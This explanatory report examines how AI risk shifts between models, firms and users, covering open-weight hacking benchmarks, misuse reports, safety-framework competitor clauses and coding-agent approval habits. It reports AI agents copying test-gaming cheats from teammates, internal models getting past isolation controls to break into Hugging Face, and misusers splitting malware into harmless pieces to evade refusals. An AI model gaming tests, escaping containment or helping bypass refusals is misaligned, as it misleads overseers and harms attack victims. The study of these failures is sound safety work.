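The estimate also depends on which achievement the testers compare. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

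K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had done this before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten. The lag, measured by the first completed attack, was therefore between three and four months. But K3 was much further behind at exploiting flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best models reached the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 of 41 flaws, while K3 never reached it.

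Moonshot released a stronger model, K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. K3.1 Pro came out four months after Mythos 5, and its weights five months after. Five months is the better figure for displacement, because until Moonshot published the weights, it could still watch what users did and cut them off.

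*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed an attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed two or fewer times in about 5% of ten-attempt tests. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

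AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot had said in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities. The model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of UK AISI's tasks. Removing an ability is attractive because the change, unlike a filter, stays with the weights when people download them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports some success in keeping whole fields of science, such as biology relevant to weapons, out of a model's training data. It is less clear that this can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

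UK AISI concluded that the lag between open-weight and closed models had broadly held, while the hacking ability of open-weight models had risen. If the lag stays at five months, the best open-weight model will always roughly match the best closed model from five months earlier, and will improve just as fast. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete UK AISI's hardest network, but two newer closed models from OpenAI have. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the current level of closed models in 2027.

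Developers can also catch up with a closed model through distillation, which means training their own model on its outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated the company's models into revealing normally hidden reasoning, which could help others reproduce the models' abilities. If distillation is an important reason open-weight models catch up, restricting access to a closed model could lengthen their lag as well as prevent direct misuse.

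### Whether people actually switch

These tests show that a blocked attacker could switch, but not that anyone has. The best public sources on actual switching are AI companies' reports on the misuse they have stopped.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the groups it banned increasingly seemed to use several models. A Russian influence operation asked ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video generators. Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files) also asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or which model they used.

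The clearest example of an actor turning up elsewhere after a ban is an influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 and called "A2Z". In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that was linked to the same actor. OpenAI described this as hopping between models, while Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) says it suggests the actor was using both companies' tools. If the actor was already using Claude before the ban, the ban may not have shifted any activity there.

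A refusal in a later case appears to have prevented very little. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The reports also described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and the use of AI models, mostly Chinese, on the organisation's own computers. This is good evidence that the operation had alternatives to ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that another model did the planning, because the staff could have done it themselves.

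Some actors can get around a refusal without switching models, by moving the harmful step outside the model. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for Russian-speaking criminals, they asked it for harmless-looking pieces of code instead. OpenAI believes they then assembled the pieces elsewhere, where the company could not see it happen.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This may be because restrictions on those models worked, or because attackers found cheaper models good enough. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so the report can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

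Company reports are limited as evidence of displacement because a company usually can't see where banned users go. If those users run an open-weight model privately, no other company can see them either. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that few people switch. Reported cases also don't show how many people gave up after a refusal, because people who give up leave no trace on another service.

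Companies could learn more by pooling their records. OpenAI already shares technical details of banned groups with other companies, and Anthropic's public report allowed OpenAI to connect the two operations. Suppose pooled records showed that 40 of 100 banned groups appeared on another service within six months, as did 30 of 100 similar groups that had not been banned. Only about 10 of the 40 moves would then be due to the bans, so counting all 40 would overstate displacement fourfold. The comparison would still miss private use of open-weight models.

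### Cheating that spreads between agents

Harm can also arise from interactions between AI systems, even when no one switches models. A company that tests its models one at a time can miss this harm, just as it can miss displacement. It does not count as displacement, because no protective measure pushed the harm elsewhere.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the faulty test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated.

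Other agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents who saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from the instructions. Agents with nothing in the record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 when not told this. But in an experiment that controlled how many cheats appeared in the record, one accepted cheat still raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

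A safety test on single agents could therefore greatly underestimate cheating in a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7% chance of cheating, the expected number of cheating agents from the test results is about one per team. But the chance that at least one agent cheats is 69%, and if the automatic check accepts that cheat and 94% of the other agents copy it, nearly the whole team will be cheating by the next round.

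Catching the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Some might have cheated anyway, because the cheating rate varied a lot among agents with an empty record. Early warnings worked better. When the record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

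Vaid also placed a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit did not always carry over. It carried over more strongly within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not.

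It is hard to say how often agents copy cheats in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Companies that run teams of agents could check their own systems by planting a cheat in a shared record and comparing the results with those of agents working alone.

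### Whether to restrict the most capable models

UK AISI argues for restricting closed models even if open-weight models catch up within months. Those months provide an adaptation buffer, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses first. A developer can also relax a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall published weights.

Some people who favour open-weight models much more also value the delay. Nathan Lambert called a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies the same reasoning to an AI takeover. If developers make closed models safe but open-weight ones remain dangerous, the closed models would have about six months to help people prepare.

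The delay does little good if defenders don't use it, and restrictions can keep the best tools from them. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on monitored closed models when they can modify an open-weight model instead. Restrictions therefore mainly affect defenders, who otherwise have several advantages. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe recommends making closed models with strong hacking abilities widely available and monitoring them for abuse. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues for helping defenders adopt AI faster, even if attackers sometimes gain access to the closed models too.

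Saxe is probably right that a determined attacker will find an open-weight model. But the companies' reports show that many attackers, including suspected state-sponsored groups, still use closed models despite the monitoring. Making stronger closed models widely available would help some of those attackers as well as defenders. UK AISI's argument also depends on defenders having the best models, so the practical disagreement is mostly about who else should have them. The case for restriction would be weaker if vetting admitted large security firms but left out hospitals and small software projects, or if the rules excluded defenders by nationality.

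*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went further than Saxe, arguing in June that open-weight models had already made the debate irrelevant. That was premature. In UK AISI's tests, the best open-weight models matched closed models from February at most, so the restrictions on Mythos Preview were still delaying access to comparable capabilities.

Lambert has since become less sure how dangerous open-weight models are. In early autumn 2026, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model he considered comparable, had been available for over a month without much visible harm. "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands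 by his earlier view but is "nervous about it". He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and turbulent period in which companies must change how they secure software.

Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures settles the question. Attackers may need longer than a month to turn a new model into successful attacks, and victims often discover a break-in much later. Disclosures count the flaws people have found, including those found by defenders, not the harm those flaws cause. Lambert cites Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site. To test Lambert's claim, investigators would need to know which successful attacks used open-weight models and whether the attackers could have managed without them.

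Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, they note that a phishing email can look like an ordinary work email. The malicious part is often in the link or attachment, which the model writing the email never receives. To be sure of stopping phishing, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. An email scanner can check the link, whoever or whatever wrote the message. This kind of defence has an advantage against displacement because switching to another model does not get round it. Likewise, Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a would-be bioterrorist might need whichever model gave the advice.

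Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in safeguards on models, including against material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also consider monitoring an advantage of closed models, because a pattern across hundreds of requests can reveal an intention that no single request does. And they acknowledge that defences outside the model place a large burden on the rest of society.

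Their argument is weaker for AI agents than for a model that writes one email. An agent carrying out a 32-step attack sees the network it is breaking into and the data it takes, so it has much more evidence of what is going on. It may still be unable to tell a criminal from a security tester hired by the network's owner. A company that sells access to a closed model could ask for proof of the owner's permission, but no one can impose that check on an open-weight model running on a private computer, so the network's own defences have to stop the attack.

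## Tracking movement between firms

Most safeguards cover only the firm that adopts them, so risk can move when one firm is more cautious than its rivals. Customers or misusers may leave for a less cautious firm. The cautious firm may weaken its safeguards because a rival has done so. A developer may also leave safety work to the firms that build on its model, or those firms may leave it to the developer. If a developer keeps a model for its own use instead of releasing it, some of the risk moves inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

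### When users leave a cautious firm

Most active users of chat assistants already use more than one, so leaving is easy. It is much less clear how often users leave because of safeguards, and strict safeguards may even attract customers. A reputation for safety can win a company customers, partners and staff, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit.

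Suppose a firm has 100 million users. Strict safeguards would allow 5 harms per million users and looser ones 10, while its rival allows 30. If nobody leaves under the looser safeguards, the firm's users suffer 1,000 harms. Under the strict ones they suffer 500, plus an extra 25 for every million who move to the rival. Strict safeguards therefore reduce total harm unless more than 20 million people leave:

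break-even share = (looser rate − strict rate) ÷ (rival's rate − strict rate) = (10 − 5) ÷ (30 − 5) = 20%

If the rival allowed only 15 harms per million, half the users would have to leave. A company could estimate the real share who leave by first giving a new safeguard to some randomly chosen accounts, then comparing how many people with and without it stop using the service. This works less well for misusers, who are few and may open new accounts.

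### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published a safety framework, a policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations referred, openly or by implication, to rivals' models when judging the risk of their own.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a clause for when a rival releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It must first judge that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and provide evidence that they are.

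In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the existing framework in September to classify its model Astra.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever its internal advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". Outsiders could easily miss this, because OpenAI has to announce an adjustment only when it uses the clause.

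Anthropic has changed its position more. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. From October 2024, its policy was that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

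The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, no longer contains that clause. It lists measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more demanding ones that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to go further in three situations, the first two of which involve models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

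| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

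Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless. The old clause dealt with the same case, so the practical effect may be similar. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing. If a comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it abandons many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous.

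As of October 2025, the other companies' clauses were vaguer. Google DeepMind had deleted a sentence that made its safeguards depend on what others did, but it could still lower security for a model if less secure public models were at least as capable. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, Meta's clause implies that if two companies released equally dangerous models at the same time, neither model would count as critical.

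### Whether total risk stays the same

The clauses assume that one firm's safeguards achieve little once a rival offers the same ability without them. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold:

- Misusers know about the rival's model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a would-be terrorist might know only the most famous model, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone. Even if most misusers switch, total risk stays the same only if all of them do.

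The assumption does not hold for accidents, because the people who suffer them are not looking for a dangerous model. Suppose two firms have 100 million users each. One firm's chatbot gives harmful medical advice to 2 users per million and the other's to 10, for a total of 1,200 cases. If the safer firm weakens its safeguards to its rival's level, the total rises to 2,000, because its 100 million users now face the higher rate.

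The clauses cover only severe harms, so they would not permit careless medical advice. But a model's escape from its developer's control is also an accident. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

A company may also misjudge its rival. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without having established whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. Judging a rival's model is harder, and because companies keep some safeguards secret, that model can look less protected than it is.

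Misjudging rivals' safeguards could cause protection to decline even if every company intended to stay safer than the rest. Suppose two equally careful firms each underestimate the other's protection by 10%, and take turns lowering their own to just above their estimate. The first drops to 90% of the original level and the second to 81%. After four moves, the level is about 66%. OpenAI's promise to share supporting information could help prevent this if rivals did the same.

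### The case for the clauses

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do frontier safety research, and the world might end up less safe.

Safeguards can also be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A careless rival could skip such monitoring and charge less. If enough users left for that rival, a cautious firm could reduce total harm by loosening its safeguards slightly to keep them.

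A published clause is also better than an absolute promise that a company quietly breaks under pressure. Critics could check whether OpenAI had met its specific conditions. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could even raise standards by giving each company a reason to show the others that it is careful.

These are good reasons not to expect one company to stop alone for years, but weaker ones for relaxing a particular safeguard. They are especially weak for safeguards against accidents, which protect the firm's own users whatever its rivals do. A better clause would apply only to misuse and would require evidence that the people a safeguard stops succeed elsewhere.

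### Passing safety work to another firm

Many AI products pass through two firms. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it, for instance to summarise doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one firm or both. The game has four steps:

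1. The regulator announces the minimums.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make the general model, and pays for it.
4. The specialist can add more safety at its own expense, and the product goes on sale.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally:

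developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
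| Model must reach 0.5 and product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the developer added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and both would earn less from a worse product.

If the specialist must meet a minimum safety level of 0.49, it has to make up whatever the developer leaves undone, so the developer contributes nothing and saves the whole cost. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no rule, and the specialist earns almost nothing.

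A weaker rule can reduce safety more. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer still gains by adding no safety, and final safety falls by 24%. Below 0.375, adding none would lose the developer too much revenue, so it adds as much as before and the rule has no effect. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot backfire in this way, because it requires at least as much safety as the firms would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue.

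A rule on the developer alone shifts the burden to the developer. The product becomes safer, but the specialist benefits from work that the developer pays for. This is also why the firms don't reach the best result by themselves. Both would earn more if each added 0.5, but once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would do better to add only 0.25. The developer can foresee this, so it adds less too. Minimums for both firms solve the problem because neither can then add less than its required amount.

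Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It assumes that customers pay more for safer products. If they paid nothing for safety, neither firm would provide any, so a rule could not reduce it. It also assumes that one firm can do the other's safety work. In practice, a company that summarises doctors' notes can't easily find flaws inherited from the general AI model, so the real product could be worse than a score of 0.49 suggests. The EU's AI Act places requirements on both kinds of firm. If a law covered only specialists, an investigator could look for backfiring by checking whether developers cut their own testing after it took effect.

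### Models that stay inside the developer

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, some of whom thought the companies should stop training new models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

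| Risk | If the model stays internal |
|---|---|
| Misuse by the public | Falls sharply, unless someone steals the model |
| Accidents among users | Fall, though products made with the model could still cause harm |
| Rivals training on its answers | Falls |
| Theft of the model | Remains |
| Misuse by staff | Remains, and staff may have tools with fewer restrictions |
| The model acting against its developer's wishes | Remains, including sabotage of the models it helps to build |
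| AI research moving faster than safety work | Remains, and could grow if more computing power goes to research |

An internal model can also harm people who have never used it. In July, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

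Outsiders lose most of their ability to check a model when a company keeps it for internal use. They can't try to defeat its safeguards, compare it with rivals or collect reports from its users, so they depend on what the company discloses. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. OpenAI applies its framework to internal agents that greatly extend what its models can do, but promises public results only for "major deployments", a term that leaves it some discretion.

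Secrecy would also make the competitor clauses harder to apply. OpenAI could not rigorously confirm the safeguards on a model it had never seen. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead depends on clear evidence that no rival is close, and that evidence would be hard to get if every company hid its best model.

### What to watch

Changes to the clauses are the easiest sign to follow. It would be worrying if OpenAI dropped its duty to announce an adjustment, or its promise to stay more protective than the rival. Automatic trackers can help, but someone has to read the text of each change they flag. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) flagged a change to another OpenAI policy that turned out to be only a new link to a featured article. Clauses show only what a company allows itself to do, so investigators should also look for evidence that its safeguards have changed.

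Market share shows whether people are moving towards weaker protection, if each firm's share is weighted by its score on a common safety test:

average protection = sum of (each firm's share of use × its safety score)

If two firms score 90 and 60 and have 70% and 30% of use, the average weighted by use is 81. If their shares become equal, the average falls to 75, although neither firm's score has changed. This average is suitable for tracking accident risk. For misuse, the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough matters more, because attackers can choose it even if it has few ordinary customers.

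Less testing time before release could show that competition is eroding safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Automation can shorten testing without weakening it, so the number of days outside experts had with the final model would be more informative than the total testing time. Finishing tests by the release date may also be too late. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

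The gap between internal and public models is the hardest of these to measure. The best measure would be the number of months between staff first using a model and its release, along with the internal and public models' scores on the same tests. Without those, outsiders must rely on hints such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased version of Claude. A widening gap could mean a company is taking more care before release, or that it is relying on models it doesn't consider safe enough to sell. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many staff and agents use the internal model, and what it can do without a person's approval.

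## Tracking movement onto users and deploying organisations

Many of a model's mistakes do no damage because the person using it notices them in time. If the model becomes more reliable, that person may check its work less carefully, and more of the remaining mistakes get through. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and staff at a deploying organisation catch 80% of the errors before they reach customers:

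errors reaching customers = model's error rate × share that staff miss = 10% × 20% = 2%

A new version halves the error rate to 5%, but staff relax and now miss 40% of the errors. Customers still get a wrong answer 2% of the time. The developer can truthfully report a large improvement, and only the deploying organisation can discover that its customers are no safer.

### Risk compensation on the roads

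In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that US law required in new cars, such as seat belts and padded dashboards. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that the equipment had not reduced deaths, largely because drivers took more risks. Some of the data suggested that part of the risk had moved onto pedestrians, with more of them dying and fewer people dying inside cars. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) describes this as a finding about mandatory seat belt laws, but US states did not require people to wear belts until the 1980s.

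The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with the theory of risk homeostasis. Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk, much as a thermostat has a target temperature, and that after a safety improvement they behave more dangerously until they are back at the target. If so, no device can reduce accidents for long unless people also lower their target.

Some of the best evidence that people compensate for safety measures by taking more risks comes from a Munich taxi fleet in which only some of the cabs had anti-lock brakes. Those cabs crashed about as often as the others, and their drivers braked harder and cornered more sharply. In a 2003 study, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use across US states. They found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that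 it made driving more careless. US road deaths per head have fallen by about 40% since 1975. Better medical care explains some of that fall, but the fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk. People seem to compensate for some safety measures, but rarely enough to cancel the whole benefit.

For AI, this suggests that users will cut back on checking most when they can see that a model has improved, when checking is tedious, and when someone else suffers from the mistakes. A filter they don't notice should have little effect on how much they check. Checking less can be sensible, since checking every answer from a model that is almost always right wastes time. Fewer checks are therefore not proof of more harm, so an investigator also has to count the errors that get through.

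### What people let coding agents do

Most of the measured evidence on AI users comes from software developers, whose tools keep records. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve actions such as running a command, but they could turn these requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

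Users who keep approval requests on approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The agent hadn't become safer in that time, so the lower rate looks more like habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a repeated warning, than risk compensation.

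An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most customers. The testers missed about eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so an agent under the classifier would have to attempt about eight times as many for the same number to get through. Keeping a person as a second check would have added little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

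Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people let it run longer. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

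People who review code carefully skip these checks too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

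Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew more about the risks of agents were less careful with them, the opposite of what we would expect if people adjusted their care to the danger they perceived. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may simply hear about more incidents, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with more safeguards. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

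Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code for open-source projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains the rise, partly because comments became rarer as approvals rose. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the agents received updates that year. To tell careless reviewing from better agents, someone would have to count the bugs that reviewers let through.

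### Who pays when something goes wrong

A contract can move the cost of a harm without preventing the harm. Developers' terms often cap their liability to a customer, for instance at the previous year's fees. If a business pays $100,000 a year for a model and the model's error costs the business's customers $2 million, such a cap limits the developer's share to 5%, and the business or its customers bear the rest.

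Courts may also stop the business from passing the loss on. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes organisations liable for the modified models they deploy.

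Making deploying organisations liable for harm reduces it only if they can act to prevent it. A hospital can decide which of a model's answers a doctor must check, but it can't retrain the model. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that the EU's AI Act asks deploying organisations mainly for procedures, such as keeping records and assigning someone to oversee the system, rather than checking whether they can use it safely. A multinational with its own lawyers and auditors falls into the same risk class as a small recruitment platform using an off-the-shelf tool. If the small firm can neither test the tool nor negotiate its contract, liability changes who pays for harm but may not prevent any.

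### Staff who turn to unapproved tools

An organisation can also push risk onto its staff's private accounts by restricting the tools it supervises. Gartner's finding that 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence of prohibited AI use is a weak measure of how common such use is. It combines suspicion with evidence, and a security leader may suspect prohibited use just because of news coverage. It also counts organisations rather than people. If only 1% of employees used prohibited tools, a firm with 200 employees would still have an 87% chance of having at least one employee who did.

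Surveying employees is more direct. Computer Weekly's *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* cites another Gartner survey, in which over 57% of employees used personal AI accounts for work and 33% admitted entering sensitive work information into public or unapproved tools. Some employers allow personal accounts, and some employees won't admit to breaking the rules, so the true rate of prohibited use could be higher or lower than 57%.

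Neither survey shows that restrictions cause unapproved use. An employer could test this by introducing a restriction in some departments first and comparing anonymous surveys from all of them. Network records would not be enough, because they would miss staff who respond to a block by putting the same confidential documents into the same chatbots on their own phones.

Tedious safeguards can have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. It also says that the payroll company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. The Gusto example is a seller's account of one customer, but it suggests that a weaker check can protect users better than a strict one if they would turn the strict one off.

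### Software flaws and the people who fix them

AI can also move risk by doing one part of a job too fast for the people responsible for the next part to keep up. The clearest case is software security. AI tools now find many flaws, but each program's maintainers still have to confirm and fix them, and all its users have to install the fixes.

By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another count reached 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. It also says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of flaws, which means the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total.

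| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published flaws | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 2-fold |
| Exploited flaws, VulnCheck | About 670, if the share was 1.4% | 1,363 by mid-November | 2-fold |
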